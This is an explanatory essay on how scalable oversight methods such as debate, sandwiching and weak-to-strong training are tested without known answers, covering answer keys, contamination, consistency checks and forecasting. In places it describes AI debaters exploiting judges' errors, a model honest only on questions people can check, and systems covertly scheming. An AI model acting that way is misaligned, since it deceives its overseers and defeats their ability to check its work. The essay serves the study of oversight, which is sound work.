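# Testing AI oversight methods when the right answers are unknown

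## Why an oversight test needs answers that its users will not have

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor, normally a person, judge or train a more capable AI system. They are needed because developers train assistants like ChatGPT by having people compare the model's responses, then reinforcing the kind of response people preferred. This works well when people can tell good behaviour from bad, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They worried about a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code for someone who cannot tell whether the code is safe to run.

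A long report raises the same problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagined asking an AI for a hundred-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, which is large-scale bond buying by central banks. An official reading it can check the arithmetic in a table and look up a few references. The official will find it much harder to tell whether the report leaves out studies that would overturn its conclusion, since that takes about as much knowledge of the literature as writing the report did. If developers reward the model for reports that readers like, it will learn to please readers, whether or not its reports are complete. A scalable oversight method tries to help the same reader supervise better, for instance by having a second AI point out a missing study, which the reader can then look up.

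People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, and Irving and colleagues gave the example of a robot's backflip. Without help, they can neither produce the report nor recognise whether it is done well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues wanted supervision that stays reliable on such tasks even after models reach roughly human level. Most of this work is about training, but the problem also arises once a model is in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers that setting, in which a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

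### How the methods work

In debate, two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue before a judge. Both see the question, state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. For the report on quantitative easing, each debater would put forward a whole report and show the judge only the passages in dispute. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason for hoping that it is. Suppose one debater gives a false count of the prime numbers below some enormous number. That debater must then give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, at least one of which must also be false, and the opponent points out a false one. They keep halving the range until a single number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With perfect play,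 a judge capable only of quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes). If the judge instead inspects one side's answer with no opponent, the judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check. The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy.

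In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. Researchers mostly use it as a comparison to show what the opponent adds in debate. In the assigned form, the experimenters randomly give the AI a correct or incorrect answer to argue for, as in the earlier work that *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews. In the open form, the AI chooses its answer. Another comparison is direct answering, where the judge answers the question without help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge reads the full exchange between a proposer and a critic in debate, one consultant's speeches in consultancy, and only the problem in direct answering.

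Sandwiching is an experimental design that can be used to test debate or any other oversight method. It uses a model that knows more about a task than one group of people, the non-experts, but less than another group, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. A language model has taken in far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much debunked research and uninformed chatter. The experiment would test whether people without medical training could get only the good advice out of it without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

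Weak-to-strong training works on the model's side of the problem and leaves the supervisor as weak as before. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct answers, to stand in for the limited human supervisor. They had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, as a ceiling. If the large model does better than the labels it learned from, that is weak-to-strong generalization. The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

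$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the score is 0.5. The hope is that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so poor labels are enough to bring it out.

### Known answers or real questions

Debate is meant for target questions, whose answers no available person can check. A team testing debate on these questions cannot score the result, because nobody can tell whether the judge picked the right winner. If the team instead uses questions it can answer, they are not target questions, because somebody could have supervised the model on them without a debate. The judge may feel surer after a debate, but this doesn't show that the winner was right, because a judge also feels surer after judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting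 the judge's errors instead of by being right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in training. One plan for AI research agents is to train them on tasks that people can check and hope that they also do good work on tasks that people cannot. Nobody can directly measure whether this works without some way to evaluate the harder tasks.

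An experimenter can measure some properties of a debate without knowing the correct answer. Irving and colleagues noted that an experimenter can see whether the judge's opinion settles or swings with each new statement, and whether the debater who speaks first wins too often. An experimenter can also see whether debaters say they don't know so often that the debate is useless, but not whether a debater who answered confidently should have said they didn't know. Bad results on these measures count against a debate protocol, but good results don't rule out that the judge is settling on false answers.

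Partial knowledge helps a little, because an expert who cannot pick the right option on a question that crosses several fields may still be able to rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses many such judgments to estimate a model's accuracy. The experts need to know less, but they still have to be right about the options they reject, and the paper's statistical check of its estimators used popular benchmarks, which come with answers.

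### How the early proposals met the difficulty

The early proposals all used questions with known answers and hid those answers from the judge. Such a question is a proxy task. The correct answers are the ground truth, and the source an experiment takes them from is its answer key.

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but in 2018 machines outperformed people on few tasks. They instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, an arrangement now called information asymmetry. Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed. One program had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the image's label served as the answer key. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge named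 the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose them, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% if not, so much of the gain came from the commitment rule. The researchers also sketched a similar game for people, using a photograph of a cat or a dog, and suggested human debates in fields where the debaters have more time or expertise than the judge.

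Ajeya Cotra's 2021 sandwiching proposal uses non-experts who lack knowledge or skill that the model has, as they would with a target question, rather than hiding a text or picture from them. The answer key exists only because a second group of people knows more. Bowman and colleagues, who ran a first simplified experiment along these lines, described a full research programme as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then mark it. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, without feedback from the experts, because no experts will be able to mark the answers to target questions.

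### Scoring, training and stopping

An oversight test should use ground truth only to score the finished result. Experimenters could also use it to train the model or to decide when to stop training, but a test that does either isn't worth much, because people applying the method to questions whose answers are unknown won't have ground truth to use.

Keeping true answers out of training is fairly simple. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the large student learned only from the small model's labels. True labels were used to train the small model during setup and to produce the ceiling for scoring. Irving and colleagues also trained their MNIST judge on labelled digits, but froze it before the debates began. Training the judge and debaters together would have assumed knowledge of the truth during the game, which they describe as "exactly what we hope to do without".

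True answers can more easily enter a test through the choice of when to stop training. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the two models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The best time to stop was therefore well before the end, and they could use the true labels to find it. On their language tasks, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. Bowman and colleagues gave human participants similar help by showing them the correct answer after each question. They conceded that this removed a central difficulty of the real task, recognising when a way of working with the model has become reliable enough to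 use.

Scoring, however, requires the answer key, even if the experimenter keeps it hidden until then. Each of the three accuracies in the formula for the performance gap recovered is measured against true answers. Showing that judges did better with debate than without it also requires those answers.

An answer key used only for scoring can still influence which method researchers choose if they consult it often. Someone who tries fifty versions of a method and keeps the best scorer has used the true answers to choose the method. Burns and colleagues scored against ground truth many times while developing their method, so they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The problem grows when AI agents do the research. In 2026, Anthropic gave teams of such agents the weak-to-strong problem, partly because its outcome can be graded. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment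 Researchers*, the recovered gap on a chat dataset rose from 0.23, the best result from human tuning, to 0.97 after five more days of work. This could happen without any student model seeing a true label. But agents that work to raise a score are using the answer key to select methods, and the figure would mean more on tasks that played no part in the selection. The convenience of a key also affects which problems researchers study. For a later project, in August 2026, Anthropic picked alignment failures that have public benchmarks and contrasted them with hard-to-supervise work such as scalable oversight.

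### The assumption behind every test

Even if a team guards its answer key carefully, its test only measures performance on proxy tasks. To learn anything about target questions from the result, one has to assume that the measured effect carries over to them. How much must carry over depends on how the result is used. To choose between debate and consultancy, a team only needs the method that does better on proxy tasks to also do better on target questions. But if someone is going to act on a verdict about a new drug, the error rate on target questions can't be much higher than it was on proxy tasks.

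Bowkis and colleagues break down a closely related assumption, about training on proxy tasks, into three parts. Good performance on the proxy must reliably indicate good performance on the true task, and both this link and the performance itself must survive the move from training to actual use. They see two ways to check a proxy, which are a theory of how models generalise that is good enough to predict the outcome, and a better way to evaluate the true task, for which they suggest scalable oversight. The second is circular for someone testing scalable oversight, because it relies on the kind of method being tested. In a talk on debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described training judges on questions with checkable answers and then moving them to much harder and stranger ones, and called whether this would work "a big open question".

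Test results might not carry over to real use because of how experimenters make the judge weak. Quoting a passage helps a judge who hasn't seen the text, but it may be no help to one who can't follow the argument. Burns and colleagues warn that in weak-to-strong tests, a small model's errors may be harder for the student model to copy than human errors will be. Their large models had also learned from text full of human-level work, so human-level answers may have been unusually easy to get from them.

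Debate might also fail for other reasons. The simplest sound argument for a true answer may be too complex for any judge to follow. A flawed argument may be obfuscated, meaning so long or tangled that neither debater can find the flaw. Human judges may have blind spots that practice cannot remove. Both debaters may make the same mistake, as a member of Bowman's audience worried, and then neither will point it out. A model that can tell which questions people can check might be honest only on those.

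## Choosing questions with an answer key

An oversight experiment needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone but that someone else, or a program, can. Such questions are hard to find because the judge has often already seen the ones with well-established answers, especially if the judge is a language model trained on much of the internet. The answer key can also be wrong, which leads the experimenter to mark good verdicts as bad.

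### Hidden passages

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. When researchers use it for debate, the debaters have the passage, while the judge has only the question, the options and whatever the debaters quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added a tool that checks whether a quotation appears in the passage. Debaters could still quote selectively, but the tool would expose invented quotations.

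These questions model a situation in which the supervisor has read much less than the AI, like the official who cannot read every study on quantitative easing. Kenton and colleagues called the judge's handicap artificial, because they expect superhuman AI to differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in factual knowledge.

The answer key is a careful reader's understanding of the passage, so it can be wrong when the passage supports two readings, such as two explanations of why a character lied. A debater who wins by arguing for the other reading then counts as having misled the judge.

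The judge may also be able to answer without the passage, because the wrong options are implausible or because a model judge read the passage in training. The experimenter can check this by asking the judge the question with no passage and no debate. Kenton and colleagues reduced each question to the right option and one wrong option picked at random, so a judge who knew nothing would score about 50%. A score well above that means the judge can answer some questions without the debate. They also tested the judge with the whole passage, to estimate roughly the highest score a debate could produce. If the two scores are close, a debate can add little. They suspected this was the case for BoolQ, another reading dataset, and noted that its short passages might be unnecessary.

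### Experts' answers

GPQA consists of very difficult graduate-level science questions, with answers from specialists. Here the judge sees everything the debaters see but knows less chemistry or physics. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the debaters had an article explaining the answer and the judge did not. Both versions use the same question set, so comparing them helps separate the effect of hiding evidence from the effect of a hard subject.

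An answer key written by experts includes their mistakes, which can range from one specialist's calculation error to a false belief shared by a whole field. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A test written by those physicists would have marked answers that doubted the aether as wrong.

GPQA is public, so a model may have seen its questions and answers in training, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated judge can be mistaken for an able one because it answers well before any debate, and the debate then appears to add nothing. Contamination of the debaters is easier to overlook because they are expected to know more than the judge. But a debater that remembers a published answer has an advantage that no debater will have on a target question. Neither problem can be detected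 from the judge's final score. If the models do much worse on new questions of similar difficulty, they were probably relying on memory.

Question sets also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most had unreliable labels or were so easy for current models that they no longer distinguished between strong ones.

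### Programs that check answers

The same team chose competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose answers are grids. A program is correct if it gives the right output on a list of test inputs, and a puzzle answer is correct if it matches a hidden grid exactly, so marking doesn't depend on expert opinion. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, which models a supervisor who can see all the work but lacks the skill or time to check it.

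A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. The team used CodeContests+, a revision of an older set of programming problems. Its makers had a language model write new test cases, which accepted fewer wrong programs and rejected fewer correct ones. A puzzle's answer key can also be unreliable if a second rule fits the examples as well as the intended one. Kenton and colleagues used school mathematics, where a program can check the final number, but faulty working sometimes produces the right number.

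The number of problems a judge solves from scratch is a first sign of what it can do unaided. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judges alone solved between 52% and 65% of the programming problems but only between 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles, so the puzzles left much more room for help. Because solving a problem is different from deciding whether someone else's solution works, the researchers also had the judges rule on the proposed answer before anyone had argued for or against it. They left open whether their results would hold for work that no program can check.

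### Planted flaws

An experimenter can also start with correct work and introduce errors. Kenton and colleagues used PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, with wrong options made by altering right ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a much larger test in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI assistance. This would resemble the hundred-page report, where most of the work is sound and nobody can check all of it.

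Experimenters know about the flaws they planted in a paper, but not about any that were already there. If a judge rejects the paper because of a genuine mistake that was already there, the key records a false alarm. A planted alteration can also turn out to be harmless. AI critics make this harder to sort out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that such critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems. Someone has to check each unexpected complaint by hand to find out whether the problem is real or invented.

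Planted flaws are also limited to what the planter thought of. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to make different errors from humans, and expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. If they are right, a team that catches 90% of planted flaws will catch a smaller share of real ones.

A judge may remember the original paper, or may notice the edit, for example because a number in the text no longer matches a table. Harmless edits would make a good control, because if judges flag them about as often as harmful ones, they are detecting edits rather than errors.

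### Settled scientific claims

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. This set tests judges who start with a false belief, as supervisors often will, while the other sets mostly test judges who don't know the answer.

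Scientific consensus can be mistaken, as it was about the aether, and a claim about recent technology can go out of date. Short claims also leave room for interpretation. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, which developers had trained to be truthful, would reinterpret the two claims until both debaters were saying the same thing, so they required each debater to keep one general position throughout the debate.

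The team measured prior knowledge by asking each judge for a verdict before the debate as well as after it. In the main human experiment, people were right 41.3% of the time beforehand. The team had arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief, so this figure does not estimate what the public knows. Two of the model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were already right about 85% of the time. They could answer most of the questions that were hard for people, so a debate could raise their accuracy by at most about 15 points but could lower it by much more. That is one reason to be careful with the paper's finding that debate helped people but not most models. The team also simulated false beliefs in model judges, but a model playing a mistaken judge may still have the right answer available.

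A judge who is asked for an answer first may then want to defend it. Kenton and colleagues instead ran direct answering as a separate condition. This is easy with models, which can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt, but a study with people needs a second group.

### Which questions drop out

All of these questions are in a test because someone could settle them. That excludes contested questions, which have no agreed answer to mark against, and open-ended ones such as requests for a research plan, since two good plans may have nothing in common. Tests also leave out very long questions, partly for practical reasons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* excluded questions on which a model repeatedly exceeded its provider's output limit, though these were under 5% of any set. Carro and colleagues limited each debating turn to 100 words so that human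 judges would keep paying attention.

Whole research topics can drop out in the same way. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) chose problems with public benchmarks, so it could not have included a problem that had none. It used three to five benchmarks for each problem, plus another that it hid from the AI agents doing the research.

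This selection effect could make debate look more or less useful than it is. A settled question probably has a decisive argument that a debater can present, such as a quotation or an input on which the program fails, while a contested question may have only many weak pieces of evidence. But the judge is also more likely to know the answer to a settled question, which leaves less room for debate to improve the judge's answers. The experimenter can measure what the judge knows by asking before the debate, but results on settled questions cannot show how well the same judge would decide without a decisive argument.

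Many questions in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, have no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is estimating the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), which they call a safety assessment.

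Researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to measure something else, such as its performance on honesty tests, and judge how much that reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. They also have to combine their evidence. Ten papers might each provide evidence that the system is safe, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models work, together they are little stronger evidence than one. Researchers learn the true outcome only after the system is in use, when a mistake may already have been catastrophic. Even then, one system that behaved well would not show whether the right probability of safety had been 95% or 60%.

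Combining evidence is particularly hard for debate, which narrows a dispute to one step that the judge can check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods cannot properly recombine probabilities that depend on one another. Reading questions and programming problems rarely require combining evidence in this way, so a method could do well on all of them and still fail on a safety assessment.

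They propose two kinds of proxy task that come closer: fuzzy work that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, and finished research whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. They also suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events. These tasks would require more judgement than a programming problem does, but the selection effect remains, because the first kind includes only work that experts can judge and the second includes only research that produced a result.

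### Answers that arrive after the verdict

Some questions have no answer when the judge rules on them but get one later. Before the debate, the experimenter writes down what will count as a yes, by what date, and who will decide. One judge gives a verdict after the debate and another gives one without it. The experimenter stores both verdicts where nobody can revise them, then scores them when the answer arrives. Since the answer key does not exist at the time of the debate, nobody can leak it and no model can have memorised it.

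Forecasts fit this procedure well. The verdict is a probability, and the usual mark is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose a judge would say 60% without a debate and says 80% after one. The debate lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.04 if the event happens and raises it from 0.36 to 0.64 if it doesn't. The experimenter needs many questions, because events with a true probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five.

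Researchers can shorten the wait by asking about events that have already happened but fall after the end of the models' training data. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 2,621 that they generated from news articles. They warn that this approach is difficult when a developer has not made clear what a model trained on. Their answer key was also imperfect, since an AI system with internet access looked up how the news questions had turned out, and it was wrong less than 5% of the time in their testing. Because news stories report things that happened, questions generated from them tend to have the answer yes, so the researchers altered names and other details to get more questions with the answer no.

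A forecast can also change the outcome, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out. If a regulator reads that a bank will probably fail and rescues it, the forecast will look wrong even if it was good. Experimenters can prevent this by keeping forecasts secret, but that no longer works once people use the forecasts to make decisions.

Bowkis and colleagues want to apply the same principle to finished research. They suggest using older, weaker models, because more research has been completed since those models' training data ended. The drawback is that these models are less like the systems that oversight is meant for.

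Computer-checked proofs could supply answer keys for questions that no person has answered. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians generally do this with software such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

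An experimenter could take one of the manuscripts without Lean code and have two AIs debate whether its main theorem is true. A judge who cannot follow the full argument would give a verdict, which the experimenter would score once someone had produced a formal proof or a refutation. This design is hypothetical, as no published oversight study appears to have used these proofs as an answer key. Its advantage over GPQA is that no expert would know the answer when the judge ruled.

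The experimenter would first have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for $n$ of 3 or more. It looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to zero solves the equation. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. An experimenter who marked the conjecture as proved because the code ran would be relying on a proof of a different statement. Running the code can also take a lot of computing power. To compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's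 author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the manuscript's own argument for it was sound. The lack of a formal proof does not show that the theorem is false, because nobody may have written one yet. A test needs false statements as well as true ones, or a judge who believes everything would get full marks. Withdrawn papers provide a few false statements. Conjectures would provide more, because a conjecture can be proved or disproved, and the judge would not know in advance which had happened.

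Many questions never get a later answer. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly nine in ten produced nothing that could serve as a key. The rest were problems the model could make progress on, which is the selection effect again. Waiting would never settle other questions, such as what would have happened to an economy if its central bank had not bought bonds. Research judgement is also hard to score. Lean can check what follows from a definition but not whether the definition was worth making, and Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

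### Checking answers against each other

An experimenter without an answer key can still catch some errors by asking related questions. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues considered a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the experimenter can't tell which. A consistency check uses questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way, and tests whether the model's answers do too.

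Researchers checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. In positions with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its rating changed by more than 0.25 when the board was rotated or mirrored. When the researchers searched for failures instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

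The same approach would work on the judge in a debate. Suppose an experimenter asks a judge 200 yes-or-no questions, each once as written and once in the negative, with a new debate each time. If the judge contradicts itself on 30 questions, the experimenter knows, without having any answers, that exactly 30 of the 60 verdicts on those questions are wrong. On each of the other 170 questions, the judge is either right both times or wrong both times, so its error rate across all 400 verdicts could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. Even if the judge never contradicted itself, its error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

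Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten checks on forecasts and found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate overall, though the link depended heavily on the check. The check that best tracked accuracy compared the probability of two events both happening with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this rule had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the simpler rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions. The researchers attributed part of the overall link to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

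The link between consistency and accuracy may not hold once developers start training for consistency. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. Improvement on one check also doesn't necessarily carry over to others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced one measure of its violations by 75% on a check involving two events both happening, but increased the same measure by 46% on a negation check. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a way to improve both consistency and accuracy by reconciling related forecasts using the reasoning behind each, but showing that accuracy had improved still required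 questions with known outcomes.

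## Sandwiching: non-experts supervise and experts mark

A consistency check can reveal contradictions in a supervisor's judgments, but only someone who knows the answer can tell whether those judgments are right. In a sandwiching experiment, experts know the answer but take no part until the end, when they mark the results.

### The procedure

Cotra's 2021 proposal, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives several examples. In one, software engineers train a model to write short programs by showing it solutions and rating its attempts. People who cannot code then try to train a model to the same standard without the engineers' help. In another example, the experts speak both English and French, while the non-experts speak only one and have a dictionary for the other.

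Before testing any oversight method, the experimenter should score the participants, the model and the experts separately, to check that the model scores between the participants and the experts. The participants can then question the model, retrain it, divide a problem among themselves or have another model explain the technical terms. Cotra wanted researchers to keep the experts out of the procedure and also to avoid using their own knowledge of the field, since a method that relies on that knowledge may not work in other fields.

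When the participants are satisfied, the experts mark the result. They compare it with a model trained under their own supervision, because a poor mark alone could mean that the participants supervised badly or that the model was incapable of the task.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. The commenter's example was a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law. An owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract than the two produce together. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cotra agreed that sandwiching might need new ideas, but thought that trying it could produce them.

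### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and no experts took part because the two question sets came with answers. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current models. One question set was MMLU, which draws mostly on practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The other was QuALITY, from which the researchers used questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

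The team hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too well without help (84% in the MMLU group and 89% in the QuALITY group). The table gives the accuracy of the other eight. The combined votes give more weight to confident answers.

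| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A single person using the model beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks. Participants on MMLU learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the answers agreed. Participants on QuALITY asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

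The assistant also made people too confident. The combined vote of the assisted participants reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those questions. In the full procedure, participants decide for themselves when the model is good enough, and people this overconfident would probably stop too early.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that sandwiching experiments were practical with existing models and that a chat assistant could help people with hard questions. They did not claim that chatting would be enough to supervise more capable systems. They pointed out that their questions had unambiguous answers, and that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model already had some training on the task.

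### Beating simple acceptance

On MMLU, a person alone and the model asked directly got the same score, so the test lacked the gap between non-expert and model that sandwiching assumes. The two could still do better together if they got different questions right. In *Confirmation bias*, researchers reanalysed the 2022 transcripts and found that MMLU participants averaged 4.5 messages with the assistant on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. A second dataset from the same team showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. The transcripts can't confirm this, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes.

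By a rough calculation, the strategy could account for the whole MMLU gain. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 57%. If the person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, the score rises to 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the participants' score, so searching the story probably helped. Both figures may overestimate the strategy's effect, since questions that people can't answer are often hard for models too.

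If this explanation is right, the gain will shrink as models learn what people know. The researchers therefore recruited 192 people online and tested them on subjects they were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with an assistant. The assistant had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was usually right. Half of them also read its arguments for both options before chatting, much like a one-round debate.

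Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the assistant's original answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from 75%, and the others scored 69%, which was significantly worse. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped on the questions the assistant had got wrong.

The counts in the paper show where the points went. Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the assistant had got wrong, but they were wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 that it had got right. In general, let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the supervisor corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the supervisor spoils. The supervisor's accuracy is $a(1-s) + (1-a)c$, which is higher than $a$ only if

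$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a supervisor to improve the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time, the share of wrong answers they correct has to be more than three times the share of right answers they spoil. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it has to be more than 19 times. These participants managed about twice. At the same rates, they would have raised the accuracy of a model that was right half the time to about 60%, and the experiment would have looked like a success.

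Accuracy isn't always the right measure. If accepting a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one only means asking for a second opinion, a supervisor who catches a third of the errors may be worth having.

The researchers then tried more committed participants with more time. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, not a significant difference. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

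The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Their scores were much more spread out than the main group's, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers, though the group was small and not randomly assigned. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would give a score of exactly 75%, and the main group's scores clustered tightly around that figure, which suggests that many of its members did little more than accept GPT-4's answers.

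Other research on people working with AI has found similar results. *Confirmation bias* cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. When the person was better, the team typically did better than either alone.

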